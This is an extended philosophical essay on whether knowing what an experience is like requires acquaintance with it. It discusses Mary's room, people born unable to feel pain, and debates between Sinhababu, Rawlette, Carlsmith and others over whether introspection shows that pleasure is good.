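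This seems the right verdict, but the example doesn't show that Mary's reason makes the difference. Erasing her memory also took away her ability to imagine and recognise red, so Cath's account explains the case equally well. Grzankowski and Tye borrow an example from Berit Brogaard to show that where an answer comes from can matter in other cases too. Tim knows from his reading how skiers turn and slow down, but doesn't know how to ski until he has spent ten days on the slopes. However, Tim also acquired an ability on the slopes, and most people would say he had been missing that ability.

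Grzankowski and Tye allow that some questions about what an experience is like can be answered without acquaintance. They imagine a nervous man who is about to see red for the first time and whose friends have told him it is like a terrifying hallucination. Mary, who has never seen red, tells him it is a lot like seeing orange, which he has seen. They are willing to say that in this context she knows what seeing red is like. If they are right, the colour-blind scientist might know what colour is like for the purpose of calming a patient but not for describing how red looks.

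### Is awareness a kind of knowledge?

Merely being aware of something may not count as knowing it. Gertler, who thinks that people are acquainted with their own experiences, objected to Russell that knowing an object seems to require thinking about it. Farkas (2019), in *Objectual knowledge*, doubts that there is any knowledge of things beyond knowledge of truths.

Duncan (2018) gives the fullest reply in *Knowledge of things*. He describes walking through a busy restaurant to join a friend, turning 28 degrees and stepping around a chair on the way. He could not have done this without knowing where things were, but he did not form a belief about every angle and distance. Similarly, he can see all 48 books on a shelf without believing that there are 48. Duncan argues that such awareness does what philosophers expect knowledge to do. It puts people in touch with how things are, gives them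 evidence, and lets them draw conclusions. It also affects blame, since a man who saw the waiter and walked into him anyway is more at fault than one who didn't see him. Like belief, awareness can fall short of knowledge, for instance in a hall of mirrors.

Duncan makes a good case that people know more about their surroundings than they put into beliefs. But his main examples involve chairs and shirts, and knowing where a chair is differs from knowing how an experience feels. Some of his points do apply to experiences, since a pain in the knee is good evidence that the knee hurts. Still, people can be aware of something and judge it badly. Someone may see a hen with 48 speckles and have no good reason to think there are exactly 48, and someone acquainted with a complicated mood may likewise struggle to describe it.

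Giustina imagines trying to explain pain to someone born unable to feel it. However many truths the person learns, she will not know pain as other people do. One could object that the person lacks only a belief that requires a phenomenal concept of pain, but Giustina answers that such a concept gets its content from awareness of pain, so the awareness is what fills the gap. She also imagines conscious creatures that can attend to their feelings but cannot form beliefs. If one has felt a certain way and another has not, she thinks the first knows something the second does not.

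Giustina says that awareness gives people information that truths cannot convey. A text message can say that someone has smashed the kitchen window, but a photograph also shows where the cracks are. Like Lewis, she holds that information rules out possibilities, and this makes her argument awkward for physicalists. A long enough message could describe every crack. If Mary's lessons were equally complete, they left her no possibilities to rule out, and seeing red gave her the same information in another form. If they did leave some, then acquaintance supplies the phenomenal information that Lewis rejected, and Conee has not saved physicalism. Giustina can accept either result, because she is not defending physicalism.

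Chris Ranalli compares someone who has seen parrots on a university campus with someone who has only heard about them from an equally reliable source. Both know the campus has parrots, but Ranalli thinks the first person is better off because she has been in contact with reality. That may be so, but she has also had the chance to learn what the parrots look like, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of contact.

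Kriegel, in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?*, discusses Ranalli's example and offers a less demanding account than Russell's. Russell thought that acquaintance could not fail, because nobody can be acquainted with something that does not exist. Kriegel's account bases acquaintance on a mental representation that makes a thing feel present, as seeing a strawberry does and thinking about one does not. The representation counts as knowledge only if the thing is there, so a man who hallucinates a strawberry has the same feeling without the knowledge. Kriegel suggests that acquaintance is easier to regard as an achievement if it can fail. His account works better for strawberries than for pains, and he allows that some introspection may be infallible.

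This dispute is partly about the word "knowledge". Giustina says that anyone who reserves the word for beliefs can still accept her main claim that a person gains something by becoming aware of an experience, even before forming a belief.

### After the experience has ended

People mostly talk about knowing what an experience is like when they are not having it. A woman who is asleep still knows what it is like to see red, but she is not aware of red. On Giustina's account, knowledge by acquaintance is attentive awareness of a current experience, so it ends when the experience does. Duncan prefers to leave memory aside, because remembered things are not present to him in the way perceived things are.

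Grzankowski and Tye argue that people can sustain their acquaintance with an experience after it ends. Grzankowski expected Marmite to taste salty and beefy, but found that it did not. He still knows the taste, because he can recall it, imagine it and, he is confident, recognise it. But someone who has forgotten the taste of a favourite childhood sweet is no longer acquainted with it, even if she remembers that she liked it. On this view, Lewis's abilities sustain acquaintance with an experience but do not constitute knowledge of what it is like.

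Sustained acquaintance resembles the way someone who has moved away still knows London, until she has forgotten so much that she can only say she used to know it. It is not direct awareness, so once the experience is over, Grzankowski and Tye's account is very close to Cath's, which combines a true belief with something like Lewis's abilities. The main difference is that Grzankowski and Tye require the person to have experienced the taste at some point.

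### One spoonful, with no trace left

Acquaintance and ability come apart more clearly when an experience leaves nothing behind. Suppose Ruth takes a drug that stops the taste of Vegemite from leaving any trace in her brain, and then eats her only spoonful. For a few seconds she attends closely to the taste and thinks that it is stranger than she had expected. Afterwards she can never imagine the taste, and if she ate Vegemite again she would not recognise it. The accounts differ over whether she ever knew what it was like:

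| Account | While she tastes it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis: she must be able to remember, imagine and recognise it | No | No |
| Nanay: she must be able to tell it from other experiences while having or imagining it | Yes, if she can tell it from other tastes | No |
| Giustina: she must be attentively aware of it | Yes | No |
| Grzankowski and Tye: she must know an answer because she is acquainted with it | Yes | No |

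Lewis's original list of abilities gives the least plausible result, because it implies that Ruth did not know what Vegemite was like even while she was tasting it. But the example does not favour acquaintance over Nanay's ability to tell experiences apart. Giustina's example of creatures without beliefs does not either, since they might be able to tell their feelings apart. Qiu thinks that Ruth would need both acquaintance and this ability.

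The best reason to think that acquaintance adds something comes from cases where someone has an ability but has not yet used it. After a surgeon changed his brain, Ed could imagine aquamarine, but Raymont thought that Ed did not know what the colour was like until he pictured it. Lewis cannot easily explain this. If picturing aquamarine acquaints Ed with its look, we can say what he gained at that moment. Giustina allows for this, since she holds that someone who manages to simulate a feeling from a description thereby becomes acquainted with it. Gertler, like Coleman, thinks that knowing what an experience is like explains the ability to recognise it, and not the other way round.

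Lewis could accept much of this. He granted that Mary becomes acquainted with something, provided that she does not rule out any possibilities by doing so. He would probably add that Ed needs only a second to picture aquamarine, so the difference between ability and acquaintance hardly matters in practice.

Past acquaintance that has left no trace matters even less to someone who needs advice. Ruth can still tell people that Vegemite was stranger than she had expected if she wrote this down after her spoonful. But she is now relying on her own testimony, and a friend who has never tasted Vegemite could read the same note. Likewise, an advisor who had once seen red but had lost every trace of the experience would have little to tell the woman with achromatopsia that the colour-blind scientist could not learn from the advisor's old diary.

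## Whether judging an experience good or bad requires first-person concepts

Pain is an easier case than colour for testing whether an advisor must know how an experience feels to judge how good or bad it is, because nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad and a few people have never felt it. Suppose that Nora, a doctor, was born unable to feel pain. She knows the neurology, prescribes morphine and has watched many patients suffer. Someone might argue as follows that she cannot grasp that pain is bad:

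1. Pain is bad because of how it feels.
2. Only a phenomenal concept of pain, which people normally get by being in pain, presents how it feels.
3. So only someone with a phenomenal concept of pain can grasp that pain is bad.

The conclusion, 3, follows only if we add that nobody can grasp that a thing is bad without thinking of it in a way that presents what makes it bad. If "grasp" means *know that*, there are counterexamples to this addition. A child can know that death cap mushrooms are bad to eat without having any concept of the toxins that make them so. The addition is more plausible if "grasp" means *understand why*, since the child does not understand why death caps are bad until she learns about the toxins.

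### Is pain bad because of how it feels?

Some philosophers reject the first premise and hold that pain is bad only because people dislike it. They can appeal to pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, doctors have reported about 30 cases since Schilder and Stengel described the first in 1928. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues presented six patients who could all identify a painful stimulus as painful but reacted to it remarkably little. If pain that nobody minds is not bad, perhaps ordinary pain is bad because people mind it. Nora could then find out that pain is bad without a phenomenal concept, because she can see that her patients want it to stop.

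Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that one can accept that pain is bad only when people dislike it and still think that disliked pain is bad because of its phenomenal quality. For example, disliking a pain may change how it feels. People with asymbolia would then have the sensation without the unpleasantness, and the unpleasantness would be the bad part.

This saves the first premise but changes which concept matters. Someone who had asymbolia from birth would know how the sensation feels without knowing what is bad about it. Nora has never had the sensation, but if she has been seasick or bereaved, she knows something about unpleasantness.

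Whether the second premise is plausible depends on what "presents" means. Nora can *refer* to how pain feels, for instance as "the feeling that makes my patients ask for morphine". She also knows a lot about this feeling, such as that a kidney stone usually produces more of it than a grazed knee. Ball would add that she has the same concept of pain as everyone else, because she belongs to a community that uses it. But she can't learn from any of this how pain feels in the way she would from having a toothache, and the second premise is plausible if it means only that.

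### One state under two names

Suppose that physicalists are right and pain is a certain brain state, N. If pain is bad, then N is bad, because "pain" and "N" name the same state, and whether a state is bad doesn't depend on which name we use for it. When Nora looks at a scan and thinks that it is bad for her patient to be in N, her thought is true because of how N feels, and she has not missed a fact about value.

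As with Hesperus and Phosphorus, though, a thinker may not realise that the two names refer to the same thing. Nora might know all the neuroscience of N without realising that N is bad, since nothing about neurons' firing rates seems to show this.

Dualists deny that pain is a brain state, but they can make a similar substitution. If a non-physical feeling accompanies N, Nora can think of it as "the feeling people have when they are in N". If that feeling is bad, it is bad however she describes it. The substitution therefore counts against the argument on both the old-fact and the new-fact view, as long as grasping that pain is bad requires only having a true thought that it is bad. It does not explain how Nora could find out that her thought is true.

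Feeling pain may not be enough to find this out either. In *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics*, Yetter-Chappell and Chappell (2012) imagine Moral-Mary, who knows every non-moral truth but has no moral concepts, and is then given them. If she is only consistent and competent with her concepts, she still cannot decide between consequentialism, on which only the outcomes of an act matter, and deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcomes. If she also has sound insight into basic moral principles, which many philosophers think people can know without evidence from experience, she can work out what is right. The colour scientist, by contrast, could not work out how red looks from physics, however much insight she had.

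If Yetter-Chappell and Chappell are right, there are two gaps between neuroscience and the judgement that pain is bad. The first is between N and how N feels, and the second is between how N feels and its being bad. A phenomenal concept of pain bridges only the first. The Stoics, for example, had presumably all been in pain, yet they denied that it was an evil. Neil Sinhababu, who argues that introspection shows people that pleasure is good, would say that having an experience can bridge the second gap too. But Nora may not need to bridge the gaps in this order. If she accepts that unpleasant feelings are bad, she only has to learn that N is unpleasant, which she can do by asking her patients.

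### Belief, justification, understanding and motivation

Nora might lack the belief that pain is bad, justification for this belief, an understanding of why pain is bad, or the motivation that normally goes with the belief. The argument is much more convincing for some of these than for others.

Nora can easily believe that pain is bad. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a genetic study, describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. She had stopped by the age of five because adults had taught her and reasoned with her, and because the sight of blood upset her. If a child who feels no pain can learn that biting her fingers is bad, Nora can presumably learn that pain is bad.

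Nora can also be justified. She has heard hundreds of patients say that their pain is terrible, and has seen them give up money, sleep and dignity to be rid of it. Her evidence is indirect, and she would have much less of it if nobody could tell her what pain was like for them. But people also rely on what others tell them for most of what they know about medicine.

It is more plausible that she lacks understanding. Guy Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) adapts Jackson's argument to an agent who experiences pain for the first time. Kahane argues that this agent gains new *normative* knowledge, meaning knowledge about value or what there is reason to do. He uses this example to argue against internalism, roughly the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what she is already motivated to do.

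Kahane's conclusion is compatible with the agent having already known that pain is bad. Her first pain could teach her *why* it is bad. Nora can say that pain is bad because it is unpleasant and makes it hard to think about anything else. If a medical student asks what is so bad about the unpleasantness, she can only repeat what patients have told her. A colleague who has had a kidney stone might not explain it any better, but he seems to know what the words are about. Still, a first pain might teach the agent only a psychological fact about why people avoid pain. Kahane has to show that it also teaches her something about value.

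The motivation to relieve pain is only loosely connected to having felt it. Nora may work hard to relieve pain because she cares about her patients, just as a father who hates football may want his daughter's team to win. Conversely, people who have felt pain do not always want to prevent it. The French neurologist Nicolas Danziger reviews some of the evidence in *Empathie et douleur* (2013). In one experiment, men saw someone in pain who had earlier behaved selfishly towards them. Reward areas in their brains became active, more so in men with a stronger desire for revenge. These men knew what pain was like, and that may be why they were pleased.

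In the abstract of a talk for PhilEvents' *Acquaintance Network Online Seminar*, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposes that people can have "value by acquaintance", a distinctive capacity to value something that she models on knowing how. If she is right, Nora might have the right belief about pain, good evidence for it and a wish to help, but still be unable to value the relief of pain as someone who has felt it can. This capacity would play roughly the same role in evaluation that Lewis's abilities play in knowing what an experience is like.

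### Pain as evidence that pain is bad

Emad Atiq makes the most developed case that acquaintance matters to judgements of value. In *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value* (2021), he agrees with Russell that acquaintance is a form of knowledge. Like Duncan, he points out that awareness gives people evidence and lets them draw conclusions, but he thinks judgements of value show this best. A person in pain has excellent evidence that pain is bad, and can conclude from this evidence that buying painkillers would be good.

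Atiq thinks this evidence is the pain itself, whereas most philosophers would expect it to be a proposition, such as that I am in pain or that pain seems bad to me. He points out that nothing is more obvious to people than that pain is bad, yet it is hard to say which proposition they rely on. He adds that someone in pain attends to the pain and not to facts about it. He also says that "I can see that the shirt is green" is a good reason for believing that it is green, but "I feel that pain is bad" sounds like admitting that one has only an opinion. People who try to justify their most basic convictions about value often find nothing to say, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Atiq suggests that this is because their evidence cannot be put into words.

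This last argument is weaker than it looks. Atiq says he knows of no studies of dumbfounding about convictions as basic as the badness of pain. If asked why pain is bad, most people would say that it hurts, which is a proposition. Atiq could reply that "it hurts" only points to the feeling, but then "I can see that it's green" may only point to the look of the shirt. People might also have trouble justifying the belief because it is so basic that they are not used to defending it.

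Several objections concern Atiq's larger claim that acquaintance is knowledge. He does not mean knowledge *that* something is so, which makes it unclear how a pain can support the belief that pain is bad. Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell argued that experience can support beliefs only if the thinker's concepts are already involved in it. Atiq replies that concepts may have to be present for acquaintance to have any value as knowledge, just as a painting might have no beauty without viewers, even though people admire the painting itself.

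Farkas has argued that knowledge of things does not belong in the same category as knowledge of truths and knowing how. Atiq answers by comparing these kinds of knowledge to friendship and pleasure, which are both good for people although nobody can say informatively what they have in common. David Chalmers agreed with him in correspondence that direct contact with things is valuable, but doubted whether we should call it knowledge. Atiq takes up this problem in a later paper, *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance* (2026), where he acknowledges that it is unclear how acquaintance could behave as knowledge does, since people have no evidence for it and cannot control it by reasoning.

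Even if Atiq is right on every point, Nora can still have evidence that pain is bad, though not the best evidence. He says that his own belief that pain is bad remains well supported when he is not in pain. His argument therefore concerns how well justified her belief is, and gives no reason to think that she cannot have the belief or that it is unjustified.

Atiq makes a bolder claim about motivation, that people who do not care about others' suffering are ignorant of something. On his account, suffering partly consists in feeling an aversion to one's pain. If Nora could be acquainted with a patient's suffering exactly as he is, for example because someone had connected their brains, she would feel his aversion too and so want the pain to stop. Anyone who does not want it to stop must therefore lack this acquaintance.

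One objection is that a person acquainted with everybody's experiences would also feel torturers' desires. Atiq replies that other desires tend to lose their urgency when someone is in severe pain, and that people probably want to hurt others only because they are not acquainted with what the victims feel. A more serious difficulty is that someone who shares a patient's pain may want it to stop for her own sake, without caring about the patient. Disconnecting their brains would then satisfy her aversion, even if the patient were still in pain.

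This argument also is not specific to Nora. No doctor is acquainted with a patient's pain, however much pain he has felt himself, so Atiq has to explain why some people without this knowledge are kind and others are not. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, he proposes that the distress people feel when they empathise approximates acquaintance with another's suffering. If he is right, the important difference between people is how readily they become distressed when others suffer, and there is evidence about this in people like Nora.

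### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can usually feel touch but have felt little or no pain since birth. The geneticist Geoffrey Woods studied a group of them in northern Pakistan and says in Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* that they "don't know what pain is". One boy there entertained others by sticking knives in his arms, and died after jumping off a roof before Woods could see him.

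Danziger, Prkachin and Willer asked how such people judge the pain of others in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study, gives details of the method. Twelve patients took part. None of them showed any discomfort at prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, pinching, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees C. They and a larger group of control participants did three main tasks:

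| Task | What the patients judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much pain, from 1 to 10, various events would cause, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference from controls in rating other people's pain |
| Faces | Whether people were in pain, from their expressions | Very similar to controls |
| Video clips | How much pain, from 1 to 10, people felt in accidents such as a gymnast's fall, with no visible or audible reaction to the pain | Significantly lower and more variable ratings than controls |

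The patients also reacted to the clips with less aversive emotion than the controls did. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire on emotional empathy judged that others were in more pain, but there was no such link among the controls. As Danziger later summarised it, patients with little empathy clearly underestimated the pain, while those with a lot of empathy estimated it correctly. "Correctly" here seems to mean that their estimates were close to those of the controls, who were also guessing.

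CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy* describes a later study, from 2009, in which 13 patients and 13 healthy controls looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations and of faces in pain, and imagined how the people felt. The patients showed normal responses in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two areas that respond both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. The researchers had predicted less activity there than in controls. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in other areas near the midline of the brain, which the researchers associated with taking another person's perspective.

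Activity in these two areas does not show that the patients feel others' pain. Danziger notes that both areas respond to many emotional events that have nothing to do with bodily pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that the areas may register only that something important is happening. It also suggests that the patients may activate them through deliberate thought, or that their brains have developed differently because they never felt pain.

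Other researchers have tried to settle the matter by dulling pain in people who can normally feel it, with mixed results. The hypnosis study found weaker brain responses to others' pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a placebo gel reduced the pain that 45 participants felt in their right hands, but they did not rate pictures of injured right hands as less painful than pictures of injured left hands. Neither study bears directly on phenomenal concepts, since someone whose pain is temporarily dulled still knows what pain is like.

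The patients' results count against the idea that people must have felt pain to judge how much pain others are in. But they do show that having felt pain helps when there are few other clues. Someone who sees a gymnast land on her back but cannot see her face has to judge her pain from something else, and most people can draw on their own falls.

But having felt pain does not make people accurate judges of other people's pain. Danziger reports a study in which emergency patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses about to treat them rated it at 4.2. Nearly all the nurses must have known what pain was like. He also reports that relatives of people with chronic pain judged pain from strangers' faces better than a comparison group did, whereas physiotherapists who treated such patients markedly underestimated it. If the relatives did better because of what they learned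 at home, they learned it mostly by observing someone else's pain.

### How much pain and how bad

The participants in these studies rated the amount of pain, and a person can do that without understanding why pain is bad. The questionnaire results are what we would expect if the patients had simply learned what other people say about dentist's drills and mosquitoes. The results for faces are harder to explain this way, but someone can learn to read a face as she learns to read a barometer. So the studies support the view that people like Nora can have justified beliefs about pain, but they provide little evidence about her understanding and only indirect evidence about motivation, from the patients' weaker emotional reactions to the clips.

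The patients do have other unpleasant experiences. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition. They could recognise spicy food as hot, could feel itching, and had the full normal range of emotions, including painful ones. If pain is bad because it is unpleasant, these people may already have a phenomenal concept of unpleasantness from grief or fear. They would then not be counterexamples to the argument, even if they fully understood why pain is bad. To test the argument properly, researchers would need someone who had never had an unpleasant experience, and they are unlikely to find one.

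The colour-blind scientist is in much the same position as these patients. He has never seen red, but he knows from other experiences what enjoyment is like. This helps him judge whether seeing red would be good for his client if its value lies mainly in her enjoyment. He is less able to judge this if the value lies in something that no other experience has.

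## Introspection as evidence that pleasure is good

According to Yetter-Chappell and Chappell, someone who knows how pain feels still needs insight into basic moral principles to know that it is bad. Other philosophers think that paying attention to the feeling is enough. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, argues that people can learn through introspection that pleasure is good, and that they have no comparably good way to learn that anything else is. He concludes that they should believe that pleasure is good, that displeasure is bad, and whatever follows from these claims, and give up their other moral beliefs. This is a cautious form of *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

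### The argument from disagreement

Sinhababu begins with an argument that seems to lead to scepticism about all of morality:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about morality.
3. So people are widely wrong about morality.
4. When people are widely wrong about a topic, they should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
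5. No process that produces moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So people should give up all their moral beliefs.

Sinhababu accepts 1 to 4. He thinks 5 has exactly one exception, so he rejects 6 and keeps the moral beliefs that this exception supports.

The first premise assumes that moral claims are objectively true or false, and Sinhababu sets aside philosophers who think otherwise. He supports the second with an example from the *Odyssey*, in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals have divided people just as deeply. Sinhababu thinks that people's values often shaped their beliefs about the facts. People who wanted men to rule women, for example, readily believed that women were less rational. This is his answer to the objection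 that people in the past shared our values but had different beliefs about the facts.

Sinhababu argues that Telemachus's mistake should make people today less confident in their own moral beliefs. He compares moral error to having an appendix. He has never seen his own, but he infers that he has one because doctors have found appendixes in other people. Similarly, if human beings generally form moral beliefs badly, he should expect that he does too.

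In a later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu defines the reliability of a process as the proportion of true beliefs among those it produces. Nobody can count the true moral beliefs without assuming which ones are true, so he proposes three indirect tests. We can ask how well the process does on non-moral questions, whether it leads people to contradict one another, and whether, given its history, it could be reliable only by coincidence.

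Sinhababu thinks ordinary moral intuition fails two of these tests. It produces most moral beliefs, so it must also have produced most of the errors, and evolution presumably shaped it to help people survive rather than to find moral truths. Adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, as many philosophers do, does not help if most of the initial judgements are unreliable. Analysing moral concepts may show that a wrong action can't also be right, but it cannot show that any action is wrong.

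A critic can question what counts as a single process. Most people who guess the number of sweets in a jar get it wrong, but this does not discredit someone who counts them. Perhaps careful reflection by informed people with nothing to gain is likewise a different process from the one that satisfied Telemachus. Sinhababu prefers to classify processes broadly, and he would ask for independent evidence that the careful kind is reliable. This request is reasonable but very hard to meet, because nobody has a list of moral truths to check the results against.

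### What introspection is supposed to reveal

The one exception is *phenomenal introspection*, in which people attend to an experience and judge what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone listening to a drum can tell how loud her experience of the sound is. Sinhababu thinks people can likewise tell that a pleasant experience is good. He admits that he occasionally doubts this. When he does, he eats or drinks something that tastes pleasant, considers the experience, and becomes convinced again.

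Sinhababu uses "pleasure" to mean the positive *hedonic tone* of an experience, or how good it feels. A massage and a promotion feel very different, but he thinks they share this quality, much as experiences of lemons and of a sunny sky share brightness. Nobody can introspect another person's pleasure, but if two people have exactly the same experience and one person's is bright, the other's must be bright too. Sinhababu says the same about goodness, so he thinks introspection supports concern for everyone's pleasure, not just one's own.

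Sinhababu attributes the belief that certain pleasures are bad to processes other than introspection. Someone who feels guilty about sex, for example, may come to believe that its pleasure is bad, although introspection alone would have led her to believe that it was good. He has a similar answer to the worry about evolution. Creatures presumably needed to know what they were experiencing to survive, so natural selection would have made introspection reliable, and the belief that pleasure is good arose as a by-product. Katz (2008) also finds it hard to see how our sense that our own pleasure is good could lose its credibility merely because it is based on emotional reactions.

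Sinhababu compares his method to Galileo's. Galileo knew his telescope was accurate about distant things on earth, so he trusted it when it showed moons around Jupiter. But Sinhababu also says a process can be reliable on one subject and not on another. We can usually believe what people tell us, but not what a compulsive gambler tells us about the next spin of the roulette wheel. He uses this example against philosophers who trust moral intuition because intuition works in mathematics. The same objection could be made to his own argument, because introspection's reliability about brightness may not extend to goodness.

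He could answer that intuition, unlike introspection, has a bad record in ethics. This answer depends on his claim that guilt and other distorting processes cause all the disagreement about the value of pleasure, and defenders of intuition can likewise blame moral disagreement on prejudice and self-interest. He is more convincing when he says that introspection has a good record with *experiences*. But that record is relevant only if goodness is a feature of an experience in the way brightness is, a view that Sharon Hewitt Rawlette has defended in the most detail.

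### Rawlette's felt goodness

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, writing as Sharon Hewitt, argued in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008) that intrinsic goodness and badness are felt qualities. On her view, all pleasant experiences have a quality that we can accurately describe only as goodness, and all unpleasant ones have a quality of badness. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, she described the felt quality of goodness as "ought-to-be-ness". Many other hedonists think that pleasure has some feel and that this feel is, in addition, good.

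She also thinks that people get the concept of goodness from this feeling, as they get the concept of red from seeing red. Someone who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still seek some things and avoid others, but would lack our concept of intrinsic goodness. (Nora, the doctor who has never felt pain, would have the concept, since she has been seasick and has presumably enjoyed a meal.) In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu finds this account of the concept in Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in the eighteenth century that pleasure gives us our first idea of natural good.

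Rawlette and Sinhababu both identify goodness with pleasure, but they disagree about how we know this. Sinhababu considers it a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. Rawlette thinks it follows from the concept of goodness that a pleasant experience is good in itself, just as it follows from the concept of a bachelor that bachelors are unmarried.

G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind. A person can sensibly ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?", whereas nobody who understands the words asks whether a bachelor is married. Rawlette answers that people who ask Moore's question may be wondering whether the pleasure is good *all things considered*, which depends on its consequences. They may also be mistaking the badness of something associated with the pleasure, such as a victim's pain, for badness in the pleasure itself.

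This explains many cases but probably not all. The Stoics may well have been wrong to deny that pain is an evil, but they do not seem to have contradicted themselves, though Rawlette's view implies that they did.

Rawlette's account of where the concept of goodness comes from also doesn't settle what it applies to. Children may get their idea of force from pushing and pulling things, but physicists correctly apply the idea to planets, which feel nothing. People might get the idea of goodness from pleasure and then correctly apply it to knowledge or friendship. Rawlette would say that they are projecting a feeling onto the outside world, as she thinks they do when they suppose that tomatoes themselves are red. She therefore has to show that people who call knowledge good are making this mistake.

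### Access to a feeling and access to its value

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that no version of this reasoning works. He accepts for the sake of argument that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that people have direct access to that feel, but he denies that this gives them access to pleasure's value. He considers two views of what value is.

*Non-naturalists* think that goodness is something beyond the natural world. Carlsmith counts feelings as part of the natural world, even if they are not physical, because to say how something feels is to describe what is the case, not what ought to be. If goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, pleasure would still feel the same, so people who introspected would be just as sure that it was good. Introspection therefore does not seem to give them access to its goodness.

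A non-naturalist might reply that this supposition is impossible, because pleasure could not fail to be good. Similarly, if 7 and 5 made 13, we would presumably still believe that they made 12, and this hardly shows that we don't know any arithmetic. This is a good reply, but it suggests that people know about goodness in something like the way they know arithmetic, which nobody learns by introspecting.

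Carlsmith adds that if people have a capacity for rational insight, they can use it on things other than pleasure. He imagines Phoebe, a physicist who has made it as clear as she can that she never wants to enter an experience machine, which would give her a pleasant but illusory life. Her hedonist neighbour Allan drugs her, puts her in the machine, and leaves her family with a robot copy that they cannot distinguish from her. Wendell sees this and is sure that Allan has wronged her, even if she now has more pleasure. Anyone who relies on rational insight to know that pleasure is good must explain why Wendell can't rely on it too.

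Another view is that introspection itself reveals goodness as well as pleasantness. Stern (2016), in *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value*, examines such claims and holds that pleasant experiences are pleasant because people experience them as good. But experiencing something as good may be different from its being good. And as Carlsmith points out, it is much less obvious that introspection acquaints people with facts beyond the natural world than with their own feelings.

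*Naturalists* identify goodness with something in the natural world, so they don't have to explain how anyone could know about a realm beyond it. But they do have to work out which natural thing it is, first by giving an account of what the word "good" picks out and then by finding what fits that account. If "good" means whatever property guides our use of the word, for instance, they should study how people use it. Introspecting a pleasure helps with neither task. Carlsmith thinks that Rawlette's argument depends entirely on her definition of goodness, and that nobody is directly acquainted with the truth of a definition.

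Sinhababu thinks something is good if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings, such as hope and horror. He takes "should" to mean that the feeling would be accurate, and he thinks feelings are accurate when they resemble what they are about. If you feel sad for a friend who is actually happy, your empathy is inaccurate. Likewise, delight that a war has broken out is inaccurate, since the war will bring suffering. The only thing that pleasure always resembles is pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everyone.

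The step about resemblance is weak. The word "red" stands for red things without being red, and a person's hope that it will rain does not obviously resemble rain. Sinhababu replies that no other natural standard of accuracy would be the same for all possible beings. That gives us a reason to accept resemblance as the standard only if we already know that morality is universal in this demanding sense. Even if this reply works, he now uses a theory of what feelings represent to connect pleasure with goodness, and Carlsmith's point was that introspection is not enough without some such theory.

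In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee disputes an assumption that makes Carlsmith's objection seem compelling, which is that nobody can derive a conclusion about value from purely descriptive premises. He thinks this may be true of conclusions about obligations, but not about how good or bad an experience is. In his view, anyone who knows what extreme pain is like and understands the concept of badness is in a position to know that extreme pain is bad. He suggests that doubters press a hand against a hot pan for several seconds and then ask whether anyone having that experience would be having a bad one.

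A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, could do this and report only that it felt terrible. Lee admits that he may have nothing to say to such a person. He aims to show that the rest of us need not give up the ordinary view, and here he has a point. The principle that descriptions never entail values is quite plausible, but not obviously more so than the claim that being burned is bad because of how it feels. Still, Lee's claim does more to help people who already find it obvious that pain is bad than to explain how they know this.

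### How well do people know their own feelings?

Even someone who accepts that feelings can reveal value might doubt that people know what they are feeling. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people make gross mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect on it patiently. Most people think they see clearly across a wide area, until they try to identify a playing card held off to one side. Schwitzgebel also says that when his wife tells him he seems angry, he may look inward and sincerely deny it, and that she is usually right.

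Daniel Haybron has similar doubts about moods. He describes a refrigerator that whines so constantly that its owner stops noticing. When it goes quiet, the owner realises that the noise was horrible and that he has a headache. If a person can overlook something that unpleasant, he can also overlook mild anxiety or a low mood that has lasted for months.

Sinhababu replies that introspection, like vision, can be reliable overall even though it goes wrong in bad conditions. He thinks that in most of Schwitzgebel's cases, people are reasoning about what they would expect to experience instead of introspecting. Schwitzgebel also accepts that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain, and Sinhababu infers that they should be able to tell what pain is like.

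This inference is too quick, because a person may know that she is in pain and still misjudge what her pain consists in, just as someone can recognise a friend's voice without knowing what is distinctive about it. Philosophers have all felt pleasure, yet they disagree about its most basic feature. Roger Crisp thinks all pleasures share the quality of feeling good, while Fred Feldman thinks they have "just about nothing in common phenomenologically". At least one of them has misjudged something he has experienced thousands of times. Sinhababu says that if Feldman is right, introspection will reveal several kinds of goodness instead of one, but this does not explain why introspection has failed to settle the question.

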